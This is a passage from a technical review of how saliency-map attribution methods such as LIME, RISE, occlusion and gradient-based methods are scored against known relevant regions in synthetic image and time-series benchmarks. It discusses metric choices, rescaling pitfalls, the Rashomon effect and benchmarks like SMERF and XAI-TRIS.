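Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that a network that sees a different background in every picture learns to ignore backgrounds, so hiding part of one no longer produces an out-of-distribution input. This seems plausible. When the background is always the same wood grain, the network has also only seen the grain interrupted where a shape covers it, so it may treat a black or grey patch as another shape.

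Two of the gradient-based methods complicate this explanation, because unusual inputs don't harm them equally. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, did about as badly as KernelSHAP on two of the three backgrounds, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame out-of-distribution inputs for this too. But Integrated Gradients also evaluates the network on altered pictures, which are blends of the original with a neutral image, and it did well throughout.

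LIME barely benefited from the varied textures. One possible reason is its default replacement value, the superpixel's own mean colour, which hides nothing when a superpixel coincides with a shape of uniform colour. This would happen on any background. (It depends on the implementation, since some versions of LIME use a fixed colour instead.)

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue more broadly that methods based on hiding parts of the input show how changing it would change the output, whereas an explanation should show what in the input produced the output. Their earlier study makes this hard to accept as the main cause. In that study, LIME also hid parts of the input, on networks trained with the same kind of shapes, and its distance from the known answer was below 0.1. The comparison isn't clean because the earlier pictures had plain backgrounds, but LIME was also given the exact outlines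 of the objects and every combination of them. Those settings could easily account for much of the gap between the two studies' results.

RISE did much better with thousands of natural textures as backgrounds than with a fixed pattern of stripes, so variety in the training images may matter more than the complexity of each background. This suggests that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues oversimplify in their 2026 review when they say that composite backgrounds, made from natural images or generated textures, particularly disadvantage occlusion-based methods because masking them creates out-of-distribution images.

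### Small shapes in crowded scenes

The newest of these datasets places small shapes in cluttered scenes. For *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) drew circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, over illustrations from the "Where's Waldo?" picture books, which are packed with tiny figures. Each combination of shape and style is a class, giving six in total. The program randomises the shape's colour, rotation, size and position, and the backgrounds have the same distribution for every class. The test pictures use different scenes from the training pictures, so a network can't succeed by memorising the training scenes.

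Domeniconi and colleagues included very small shapes because many attribution methods produce coarse blobs that look adequate when the object is large. Four networks, two of them recent designs, reached about 99 percent accuracy on the test pictures.

LIME and KernelSHAP were among the ten attribution methods they ran, but they used the dataset to test which quality measures agree with the known answer and don't report how close each method came to that answer. Their new measure, ARCC, agreed best. It combines a deletion test with checks on the size and stability of the map. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, LIME's ARCC score was between 0.14 and 0.26 and KernelSHAP's between 0.18 and 0.25, depending on the network, where higher is better. DeepLift, a gradient-based method, scored 0.54 on one network but only 0.07 on another. The important region isn't known in these photographs, so the scores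 are weak evidence of how well LIME and KernelSHAP work on small shapes or cluttered images.

Methods that hide large cells will probably have trouble with small regions. The lesions that Budding and colleagues drew each cover about 79 pixels of a 140 by 192 image. RISE's usual 7 by 7 grid would divide that image into cells of roughly 20 by 27 pixels, about seven times the area of a lesion. Random shifts of the grid would help RISE find the lesion's centre, but the map would still assign importance to a lot of healthy tissue. A finer grid would reduce this problem but add noise.

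None of the studies above measures how a perturbation-based map changes with the size of the object. Sizes vary at random in the shape datasets, but the published averages combine results for large and small objects. Sorting the same results by object size would take little effort and provide much of the missing evidence.

### One picture, two labels

In all the datasets described so far, the important region is the most conspicuous object or part of it. A method that outlined objects without using the network could score well on many of these datasets.

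Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used the same pictures for two different tasks. They made a semi-synthetic dataset by cutting objects such as dogs, birds and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasting them at random positions onto scenes from another, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The dataset has 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 combinations of ten object types and ten scene types, so an object gives no clue to the scene, or the scene to the object. Each pasted object measures between a third and a half of the scene.

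Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. They checked what each network relied on by removing either the object or the scene from the images. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

| Picture | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
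| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The object network needs the object and the scene network needs the scene. This is much stronger evidence than high accuracy alone, though it doesn't show which part of the dog or the bedroom a network uses.

Yang and Kim test an attribution method by comparing its maps for the two networks on the same pictures. They average the scores of the pasted object's pixels in each map, then subtract the scene network's average from the object network's. A good method should produce a large difference. They use a difference because nobody knows exactly how much importance the object should have in either map. If they only required the object to score low for the scene network, a method that gave zero to every pixel would pass.

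Most of the methods compared were gradient-based, and none was a perturbation-based saliency method. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, produced the largest difference among the saliency methods. Changing the objects' size and location had little effect on the measure.

They also varied an object's importance in smaller steps by training ten scene networks. In the first network's training pictures, a dog appeared in every bamboo forest but in no other scene, so the dog was enough to identify the scene. In the second network's pictures it appeared in two types of scene, and so on up to the tenth, where it appeared in all ten and no longer helped to tell them apart. Removing the dog from pictures of bamboo forests reduced the first network's accuracy from 97 to 78 percent, but the last network's only from 95 to 93 percent. The dog's score in a saliency map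 should fall in the same way from the first network to the last. Grad-CAM's scores followed this pattern fairly closely, while guided backpropagation drew the dog's edges almost regardless of its importance.

But guided backpropagation came closest to the known answer on the textured pictures of shapes. The two results can both be right, because drawing the edges of objects works well when the objects matter but poorly when the network has learned to ignore them. In the review, no single method was best across all sixteen designs, probably in part because the tasks differ in this way.

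LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE would be worth running on Yang and Kim's pictures. The object network remained accurate when plain grey replaced the whole scene, so grey is at least a tolerable replacement for the background in these pictures. The scenes without pasted objects also provide the true background behind every object, so a perturbation-based method could remove the object without leaving a hole.

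### What accuracy is supposed to show

Apart from Yang and Kim's removal checks, the main evidence that these networks use the intended region is that they get the labels right. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, whose networks were more than 93 percent accurate, make the strongest assumption: a network that correctly estimates their function must also have learned the weight of each shape. Domeniconi and colleagues argue more cautiously that, with 99 percent accuracy and uninformative backgrounds, it is reasonable to assume that the mask matches what the network uses.

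Randomised backgrounds partly justify this. A network cannot reach 99 percent on new scenes from the background alone, so it must use the shape, but it need not use all of the shape or only the shape. Domeniconi and colleagues treat any background highlighted in a saliency map as a definite error. However, their classes include filled and empty circles, and the inside of an empty circle is background. A network may well use that area to tell the two apart. If the mask covers only the drawn line, a map that correctly highlights the inside will lose points.

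## How is a saliency map scored against the known region?

Even with a correct mask, an evaluator has to score how well a saliency map matches it. There are many ways to compute this score, and they often rank the same two maps differently.

Suppose a model uses 10 of an image's 100 pixels and ignores the other 90. Let $G$ be the set of relevant pixels and $a_j$ the score a map gives pixel $j$. Map A gives 1 to five of the relevant pixels and 0 to everything else, so it misses half of the region but marks no irrelevant pixels. Map B gives 1 to all ten relevant pixels and 0.2 to each of the other 90, so it finds the whole region but also faintly marks every irrelevant pixel.

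### Counting pixels and weighing them

The simplest scores treat each pixel as either marked or unmarked. The evaluator picks a threshold $\tau$, and $T$ is the set of pixels with $a_j \ge \tau$. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant pixels that the map marks:

$$P = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}, \qquad R = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

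F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. At a threshold of 0.5, map A has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, while map B scores 1 on all three. At a threshold of 0.1, A's scores stay the same, but B now marks the whole image, so its precision falls to 0.1 and its F1 to 0.18.

In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan scored each map at more than 50 threshold settings and recorded both the average and the best result. The best result makes a map look better than it would in practice, because finding the best threshold for each map requires already knowing the correct answer.

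Soft scores avoid thresholds by weighting each pixel by its score. With $g_j = 1$ for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest, Zhang and colleagues use

$$P_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad R_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|},$$

after scaling the map to lie between −1 and 1. Map A's scores are again 1 and 0.5. Map B's haze adds up to $90 \times 0.2 = 18$, so its soft precision is $10/28 = 0.36$. Its soft recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.53.

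If a map has no negative values, soft precision is the share of the map's total that falls inside the known region. Kim and colleagues call this the "attribution focus level", and Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call it "relevance mass accuracy". The CLEVR-XAI benchmark uses a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. For simple questions, the known region is the one object that the question is about.

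Mean absolute error is the average of $|a_j - g_j|$ over all pixels. It is 0.05 for A, which is wrong by 1 on five pixels, and 0.18 for B, which is wrong by 0.2 on ninety pixels.

### Using only the order of the pixels

Other scores depend on which pixels rank highest. The evaluator takes the $K$ highest-scoring pixels, usually with $K$ equal to the size of the known region, and counts how many of them are relevant. Arras and colleagues divide this count by $K$ and call the result rank accuracy. Intersection over union instead divides the number of pixels that the two sets share by the number that belong to at least one of them:

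$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{|T_K \cup G|}.$$

When both sets have $K$ pixels, a rank accuracy of $r$ gives an IoU of $r/(2-r)$. The two scores therefore always put maps of a single image in the same order, although IoU is lower except when both scores are 0 or 1. An IoU of 0.5, which Kim and colleagues treat as a lenient pass mark, requires two thirds of the top pixels to be relevant.

Arras and colleagues object that IoU favours maps that cover the whole object, when a classifier may use only part of it. They say that both of their own scores avoid this problem, but only the share inside the region does. Map A gets 1 on that score but only about 0.5 on rank accuracy, because the remaining places in the top ten have to go to pixels with a score of 0. If the model used only the five pixels that A highlights, rank accuracy would penalise a faithful map, as IoU does.

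Keeping only a map's top $K$ pixels also discards information. Kim and colleagues give the example of a map that assigns 1 to a relevant object, 0.8 to an irrelevant one and 0.001 to the background. The top $K$ pixels are exactly the relevant object, so its IoU is 1 and the irrelevant object's is 0, even though the irrelevant object receives 24 percent of the total score. In their results for gradient-based methods, the share of the total score inside the correct region fell as more irrelevant objects appeared in a picture, but IoU hardly changed. They also found that IoU is sensitive to the choice of $K$.

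The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, uses every possible threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of relevant pixels above the threshold against the share of irrelevant pixels above it, as the threshold falls. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, counting ties as half. B gets a perfect 1, and A gets 0.75.

B would still get an AUC of 1 if its haze were 0.99 instead of 0.2. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014), which is about predicting where people look, gives a similar example of two maps that have the same pattern but very different strengths and get the same AUC.

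### Scores from research on human gaze

Two further scores come from this research on gaze, where the correct answer is a map of how often people looked at each place. Both first rescale the saliency map and the correct answer so that each adds up to 1. Call the results $p$ and $q$. The similarity score SIM adds up their overlap, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly $p$ approximates $q$:

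$$\text{SIM} = \sum_j \min(p_j, q_j), \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_j q_j \log\left(\epsilon + \frac{q_j}{\epsilon + p_j}\right).$$

SIM ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Lower KL is better, with 0 for a perfect match. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The constant $\epsilon$ can determine most of the result. Map A gives 0 to five relevant pixels, and each adds a term that would be infinite without $\epsilon$. A's divergence is 16.5 if $\epsilon$ is about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, but about 6.6 if $\epsilon$ is $10^{-7}$. Map B has no zeros, so its divergence is 1.0 with either value.

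Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, found the same sensitivity with real gaze data. When they used one person's gaze to predict where a large group of people looked in the same picture, the average KL divergence was 6.19. A map with the same value everywhere scored 2.09. The uniform map scored better, despite containing no information, because one person leaves many places in a picture unvisited.

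### Maps that ignore the model

The table adds three trivial maps to A and B. One gives every pixel a value of 1, one is blank, and one gives each pixel a random value between 0 and 1. The figures for the random map are approximate averages. Ties in the top ten are broken at random.

| Score | Map A | Map B | 1 everywhere | Blank | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft precision | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.10 | undefined | 0.10 |
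| Soft recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Soft F1 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.17 |
| IoU of the top 10 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SIM | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.10 | undefined | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 16.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | undefined | 2.6 |

A scores better than B on soft F1, SIM and absolute error, but worse on IoU, AUC and KL. Someone looking for every part of an image that might matter would probably prefer B, while someone who wants to be sure that a marked pixel matters would prefer A, so no single score can rank the two for both people.

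A blank map has an absolute error of only 0.10, because most pixels are irrelevant and it correctly assigns them zero relevance. It therefore scores better than B, even though B ranks every pixel correctly. The problem is greater in tests that plant a small trigger in an image and score maps by absolute error, because the blank map's error is then even smaller.

Soft precision is undefined for a blank map, because it divides zero by zero. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, returned maps of all zeros for some of the questions in Arras and colleagues' benchmark, and they left these cases out. Grad-CAM's average score therefore covers only the questions where its map wasn't blank.

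Random maps are easy to beat. Kim and colleagues also include an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a picture without using the model. Its soft precision could be high for a single shape on a plain background, so an attribution method's score is evidence that the map reflects the model only if that score is higher than the edge detector's.

Location can be just as easy to exploit. The "pointing game" counts a map as correct if its highest pixel is inside the region, which Tjoa and Guan call "extremely loose". Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre does well on ordinary photographs. In Bylinskii and colleagues' gaze data, a blob in the middle of every picture had a SIM of 0.45, compared with 0.38 for one person's actual gaze. Randomising the position of the relevant object removes most of this advantage.

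### Where a map's zero lies

Before scoring a map, evaluators usually rescale it. For a perturbation-based method, this step can make the difference between failing and passing.

For the model that looks at only one pixel $c$, RISE gives 1 to $c$ and 0.5 to every other pixel. In an image of 100 pixels, the soft precision of this map is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 99 \times 0.5} \approx 0.02.$$

Subtracting the map's minimum leaves 0.5 on $c$ and 0 elsewhere, which raises the soft precision to 1. The AUC is 1 both before and after the subtraction, because $c$ ranks above everything else in both maps.

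On a row of pixels, occlusion with a three-pixel-wide patch gives $c$ a third of its total score. It therefore ranks well above the raw RISE map but below the shifted one.

But a soft precision of 1 also assumes an unlimited number of masks. With 8,000 masks, the irrelevant pixels would average roughly 0.02 above the minimum. All 99 of them would add up to about 2, compared with 0.52 for $c$, so the soft precision would be about 0.21. RISE would again score below occlusion, because soft precision adds up small errors over all the irrelevant pixels.

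Subtracting the minimum makes sense for RISE, whose constant background comes from the way it defines importance. For occlusion, zero means that hiding the pixel did not change the output. If an occlusion map has 0.2 all over the background, the model's output fell when the patch covered the background. Subtracting 0.2 would hide this and turn map B into a perfect map. An evaluator should probably choose the rule for each method from its definition, rather than apply one rule to all, and also report a score that depends only on the ranking.

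Dividing by the largest value, another common step, makes the whole map depend on one pixel. Suppose ten pixels are relevant, and a map gives 10 to one of them, 1 to each of the other nine and 0 to the rest of the image. After the division, the nine have 0.1 each, and the soft recall is 0.19 although the map marks exactly the right pixels. Tjoa and Guan tried cutting off extreme values before rescaling. This changed the precision and recall of the gradient-based methods they tested, but didn't always improve them.

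In gaze research, the way a map is prepared can change its score substantially. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) prepared maps from each of six gaze models in several ways, each suited to a different score. DeepGaze II had a SIM of 0.68 with a map prepared for SIM but only 0.46 with one prepared for AUC. AIM, the weakest of the six models, reached 0.56 with a map prepared for SIM, which was higher than DeepGaze II's score with the AUC map.

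### Negative scores and colour channels

Many methods give negative scores to pixels that lower the model's output. The known region often has no negative part, so the evaluator has to decide how to handle the negative scores.

If a map has 1 on the ten relevant pixels, −1 on one irrelevant pixel and 0 on the other 89, taking absolute values gives a soft precision of $10/11 = 0.91$. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 instead requires subtracting the minimum, which raises the RISE map's score. Here it moves the zeros up to 0.5, and the soft precision falls to 0.18.

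Taking absolute values can be too generous, because a method gets credit for finding a relevant pixel even if it gets the direction wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network that they built to name the most common colour in a picture. Pixels of the named colour raise its score, and pixels of competing colours lower it. DeepSHAP, a gradient-based method that approximates Shapley values, reached the pass mark of 0.5 in F1 when they ignored the signs, but failed when they scored positive and negative pixels separately, because it did not reliably assign the right signs to the relevant pixels it found.

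Tjoa and Guan had a related problem with DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, which often gave negative scores to parts of the cell they considered relevant. They suggest that taking absolute values would improve its recall. This is reasonable if the map only needs to show where the evidence is, but not if its user reads negative values as evidence against the class.

Gradient-based methods typically return separate scores for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, so the evaluator has to choose how to combine them. If red gets 1 and green and blue get −0.5 each, their sum is 0, though all three influenced the output. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and reported the best one for each method and score. Someone explaining an ordinary network could not choose this way, because they would have no known region to check against. RISE, LIME and occlusion normally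 hide all three channels together, so their scores don't need combining. Picking the best combination therefore gives gradient-based methods extra chances to score well when they are compared with these methods.

### Small regions

A map with the same value everywhere has a soft precision equal to the region's share of the image. It scores 0.10 if the region fills a tenth of the image and 0.50 if it fills half. A score of 0.50 is enough to reach a common pass mark, even though the map contains no information about the model.

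The same haze also lowers soft precision more when the region is small. In a picture of 100 pixels, a map like B, with 1 on the region and 0.2 elsewhere, has a soft precision of 0.83 if the region is 50 pixels, 0.36 if it is 10 and 0.05 if it is one. An average over pictures with objects of different sizes will therefore partly reflect those sizes.

When the relevant region is small, a map can have a high AUC even if most of the area it highlights is irrelevant. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels. If the relevant region has 100 of them, a map with an AUC of 0.99 could still rank an average of 500 irrelevant pixels above each relevant one. It would help if papers reported the size of the region and the score of a random map beside every result.

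### An early test on time series

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) made early use of weighted precision and recall in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They filled each synthetic input, which has 50 features measured at 50 time steps, with random noise, then added a constant to a known set of values for one class and subtracted it for the other. Combining ten layouts of these informative values with seven kinds of noise gave 70 datasets.

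The tests covered six gradient-based methods and four perturbation-based ones, counting sampled Shapley values. The networks included recurrent networks, convolutional networks for sequences, and transformers. All reported results come from networks with more than 95 percent accuracy.

Ismail and colleagues weighted each value by its saliency, because the scores fell off roughly exponentially with rank and counting the top values equally would have ignored large differences between them. At each cut-off, they marked the highest-ranked values that together made up a given share of the total saliency. Precision was the share of the marked saliency that fell on informative values. Recall was the share of the informative values' saliency that they had marked.

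Unlike Zhang and colleagues' recall, this one adds nothing to the denominator for an informative value with a saliency of 0, so map A gets a recall of 1 despite missing half of the region. The area under the recall curve is also hard to interpret under the formula as written. A map with all of its saliency inside the region has a recall of 0.3 when the cut-off takes the top 30 percent, and so an area of 0.5 overall. A random map gets about the same area. Precision is the more useful of the two measures.

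The comparison was a random map, made by shuffling the scores in a map from a randomly chosen attribution method. This is a better random map than one with evenly spread values because it keeps the few very high scores that real maps have.

Many of the methods scored little better than the shuffled maps. The type of network affected precision and recall more than anything else, and the attribution methods did not clearly differ from one another. The maps usually marked the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature at those times. When the researchers treated the same series as a picture and trained an ordinary image network on it, the maps separated the informative values much better.

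One layout places a box of informative values in the middle of the series. With a convolutional sequence network, the area under the precision curve for this layout was 0.33 for the plain gradient and 0.34 for DeepSHAP. The normal-sized box contains more than 35 percent of the values. If these scores are for the normal-sized box, as the dataset's name suggests, they are no better than chance.

Ismail and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring values with fresh noise from the process that generated the data, which avoids the out-of-distribution inputs of the usual deletion test. The methods that caused the steepest falls in accuracy still mostly had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not show that a map was correct.

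One way to improve the maps is to hide one time step at a time and measure how much the saliency map changes, then do the same for individual features at the important time steps. Multiplying the two results gives each value its new score. In the example with the box, this raised the gradient's precision from 0.33 to 0.38 but took much more computation.

A known region defined by how the data were generated may include informative values that the network doesn't need. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues address this in their 2026 benchmark, which they present as the first of its kind for time series. They turn the outlines of synthetic birds into time series and measure a segment's importance by how much the trained model's output changes when they remove the corresponding body part. They score the maps with SIM, KL and AUC, which rank the attribution methods differently.

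## Does a model trained on synthetic images use the region it was meant to use?

Scoring a saliency map against the known region measures faithfulness only if the network uses that region. For most of the synthetic datasets described so far, the main evidence for this is the network's accuracy, but equally accurate models can rely on different features.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses agree on the facts of an incident but tell very different stories about it. For example, a regression limited to five of 30 variables can use any of about 140,000 combinations, and usually many of them come within 1 percent of the lowest error. In three such equations that Breiman writes out, only one variable appears more than once, and its coefficient is 22 times as large in one equation as in the other. Neural networks behave similarly.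 Breiman trained a small one 100 times on the same data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, accuracy averaged about 86 percent and varied very little within a pool. Yet for up to half of the test photographs, at least two of the near-best networks in a pool gave different answers. Their saliency maps also differed, for occlusion and for three gradient-based methods. Apicella and colleagues warn that differing maps do not prove that the networks work differently, because that conclusion assumes the maps can be trusted.

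For anyone scoring maps, the trouble is that a region fixed by the picture is the same for every network. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, point out that such a test rewards the same map for every equally accurate model, whatever each model uses. (Their own experiments use tables of numbers, not images.)

### A network that ignored half of the answer

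Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this problem using a training set of two pictures, one per class. The first has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The second has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Either object in a picture is enough to distinguish it from the other picture, so the designer of such a dataset would naturally include both in the known region.

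The trained network classified both pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues then split each picture into two, one with only the central object and one with only the object at the edge. The network's accuracy was 100 percent on the edge objects but only 50 percent on the central ones. There was one picture per class, so it must have given both central objects the same label. A map of the original pictures that marked both objects would have matched the known region perfectly but been wrong about the central object.

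This is a very small demonstration. The network never had to generalise, and it could tell the edge objects apart by their position without recognising any shape. The test also doesn't prove Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the network completely ignored the centre, because the central object could have changed the class scores without changing the predicted class. But it does show that a network can reach perfect accuracy while relying much more on one of two equally informative objects.

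Larger experiments found such preferences too. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) used datasets of 30,000 synthetic images in which a symbol, a pattern or both indicated the class. When tested on each cue alone, the networks favoured the less abstract one. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) used images in which two features, such as colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. In every pairing, one feature was much easier to recover from the trained network's internal activity: colour rather than shape, and shape rather than texture. This is less direct evidence, since a network can represent a feature without basing its answer on it.

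According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), networks can favour a less predictive feature if it is more "available", for instance because its signal is stronger. Someone designing synthetic images therefore can't assume that a network will use the most informative region.

One response is to count more than one map as correct. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) uses data generated from logical formulas and finds every smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine the class. It then checks whether a map's ranking matches any of these sets. For the two pictures above, this test would accept a map that marks either object. It would not penalise a map for which object the network uses, but it would also accept a map that marks the centre when the network uses the edge.

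### Every combination of three objects

The alternative is to train the network on pictures in which the objects appear independently of one another. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar built their benchmark SMERF (Simulated ModEl Reasoning Evaluation Framework) this way. Each picture has a black background of 64 by 64 pixels and up to three white objects at random positions: a letter, a box of 10 by 10 pixels and a box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups of pictures.

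A rule then assigns a label to each group. In Kim and colleagues' main example, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present, so three groups are labeled 1 and nine are labeled 0. This is a simplified version of the network that detects a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove, with the boxes standing for the hitter and the glove and the letter for the bat. Kim and colleagues trained a network on 6,000 pictures from each group labeled 1 and 2,000 from each group labeled 0, so that both labels were equally common, and tested it on 500 new pictures from every group.

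| Boxes in the picture | Correct label | Accuracy with no letter | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| small box only | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| large box only | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| both | 1 | 100% | 96.8% | 97.6% |

Comparing groups of pictures that differ in only one object shows whether the network relies on that object. The network outputs 1 for pictures with both boxes and 0 for pictures with only the large box, so it must be using the small box. The same comparison shows that it uses the large box. Adding a letter hardly ever changes the output. The known region for a picture with both boxes is therefore the two boxes, without the letter.

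The groups with letters also prevent a network from using total white area as a shortcut. Without letters, this area would be 116 pixels in pictures with both boxes and at most 100 in the others, so a network could get every label right by measuring it. With a letter of 16 pixels or more, the shortcut fails because the letter and a large box can cover as much area as the two boxes.

The few errors in the last row matter because they suggest that the letter slightly influences a network that is supposed to ignore it. The network was never wrong about two boxes on their own, but it was wrong in 16 of 500 pictures that also had an A and in 12 of 500 that also had a B. A faithful map might therefore give the letter a little weight. Under more complicated rules, accuracy in the worst group fell to 90 percent. The known region is close to, but not exactly, what these networks use.

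### Results for seven rules

Kim and colleagues trained networks on seven rules. In two of them, the label depends on a single object, through either the presence of the large box or the identity of the letter. In the other five, including the one about both boxes, several objects jointly determine the label. Four of these five are conditional. In one, for example, the small box determines the label if the large box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise.

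They tested ten attribution methods, some in several variants. All ten, including DeepSHAP, are gradient-based. They did not test occlusion, RISE or LIME.

The table shows which methods had an average score that reached the pass mark of 0.5 on each measure. The first measure is the overlap between the map and the known region (IoU), and the second is the share of the map's total score inside that region. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backwards layer by layer.

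| What decides the label | Average overlap above 0.5 | Average share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| one object | most methods | most methods, but not the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet or guided backpropagation |
| several interacting objects | none | Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, narrowly |

Results differed widely between groups, which the averages don't show. Even when a single object determined the label, only one variant of DeepLIFT gave that object more than half of the total score in every group that also contained irrelevant objects. When objects interacted, only one variant of LRP did comparably well, and only on the rule about both boxes. Under the conditional rule described above, 13 of the 15 variants did worst on pictures with a large box and the letter B. The network should use only the box in these pictures, but most methods gave more weight to the letter.

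These failures would mislead someone who used the maps to find out which rule a network follows. Integrated Gradients was among the best methods, but it highlighted essentially every object under every rule. In their conference presentation, Kim and colleagues show maps from four networks and ask whether any relies only on the letter. Two do, but they argue in the paper that users can't reliably identify such networks from the maps.

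Kim and colleagues used a larger network for the interacting rules, which could have caused the lower scores. But they found the same drop with AlexNet and VGG16, two standard designs. They also trained networks to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture meant to fool the network. This training raised the scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad when one object determined the label, but scores still fell when several objects did.

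The attribution methods put a smaller share of the score on the relevant objects as irrelevant ones are added, but so would a map that simply copied the picture. If the large box is relevant and is the only visible object, the copy's share is 1. Adding the small box reduces it to 100/116, or 0.86, and adding a letter reduces it further. The methods may therefore be partly reproducing whatever is bright. A high share in a picture with only relevant objects is also weak evidence for a method, because the copy gets a high share there too.

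Black backgrounds probably raise the scores of some methods. Integrated Gradients multiplies its result for each pixel by the difference between that pixel and the same pixel in a reference image. If the reference is black, every background pixel gets zero, even if the network uses it. The four methods that failed to reach an average share of 0.5 with one decisive object don't multiply by the pixel's value, so black backgrounds don't raise their scores in this way.

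When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, scores fell further. In the worst group, every method scored far below 0.5 even with one decisive object. Random noise in the background also lowered scores, but by less. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from the backgrounds, and the loss of the automatic zeros probably contributed. The networks were also slightly less accurate on photographs (93 percent for the rule about both boxes), so it is less certain that they used the intended region.

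### What about perturbation-based methods?

There seems to be no published test of occlusion, RISE or LIME on these tasks, although the pictures suit these methods well. The background is black, so painting a whole object black turns a picture from one group into a picture from another, which usually also appears in the training set. The resulting picture is not out-of-distribution.

If a network follows the rule about both boxes exactly, hiding either box while everything else is visible lowers the output from 1 to 0, and hiding the letter changes nothing. Occluding whole objects would therefore give each box a score of 1 and the letter 0. LIME with equal weights and KernelSHAP, also applied to whole objects, would give each box 0.5 and the letter 0. All three maps would mark the right objects.

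But ordinary patches and masks would cut through the objects. A patch that hides all but one corner of the large box can leave a white 4 by 4 pixel square identical to the small box. RISE's usual 7 by 7 grid would have cells about 9 pixels wide, slightly narrower than the large box, so its masks would often leave fragments that the network never saw in training. The methods' performance would depend on how the network responds to these fragments, which the published accuracies don't measure.

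The closest available evidence comes from *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark whose pictures contain shapes like Tetris pieces on a noisy background. In its XOR task, described in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), every picture contains a T and an L, and the program either adds each shape to the background or subtracts it. The label is 0 if it treats both shapes the same way and 1 if it treats them differently. If all four combinations are equally common, neither shape alone gives any information about the label:

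$$P(Y = 1 \mid T) = P(Y = 1 \mid L) = \tfrac12.$$

A network that does better than chance must therefore use both shapes. Here accuracy alone establishes what SMERF needs separate groups to check.

LIME did not produce meaningful explanations on the benchmark's larger images (64 by 64 pixels) but did better on the smaller ones (8 by 8). *XAI-TRIS* suggests that image size was the problem. If so, we can learn little from the failure about how LIME handles interacting objects, and nothing about occlusion or RISE.

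### What the group check leaves open

The groups show which objects a network relies on, but not which pixels within those objects. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a network that recognises squares uses the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners. The same question applies to the boxes in SMERF.

Suppose a network recognises the large box by the contrast at its border, relying equally on each pixel in the box's outermost white ring and in the black ring just outside it. The white ring has 36 pixels and the black ring has 44. A perfectly faithful map would therefore put only 36/80, or 45 percent, of its score inside the box and miss the pass mark. For the small box, the share would be 12/32, or 37.5 percent.

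An experimenter could test for this with hollow boxes or boxes without corners. But if the network had never seen such boxes, its response might be erratic, and adding them to the training set could change which pixels it learns to use.

With conditional rules, it also isn't always clear which objects count as used. Under the earlier rule, the small box determines the label if the large box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise. A picture with only the large box and an A has the label 0. Kim and colleagues take the large box as the known region, but removing either the large box or the A would leave the label at 0. Adding the small box would change the label to 1, but a saliency map can't mark an object that isn't in the picture.

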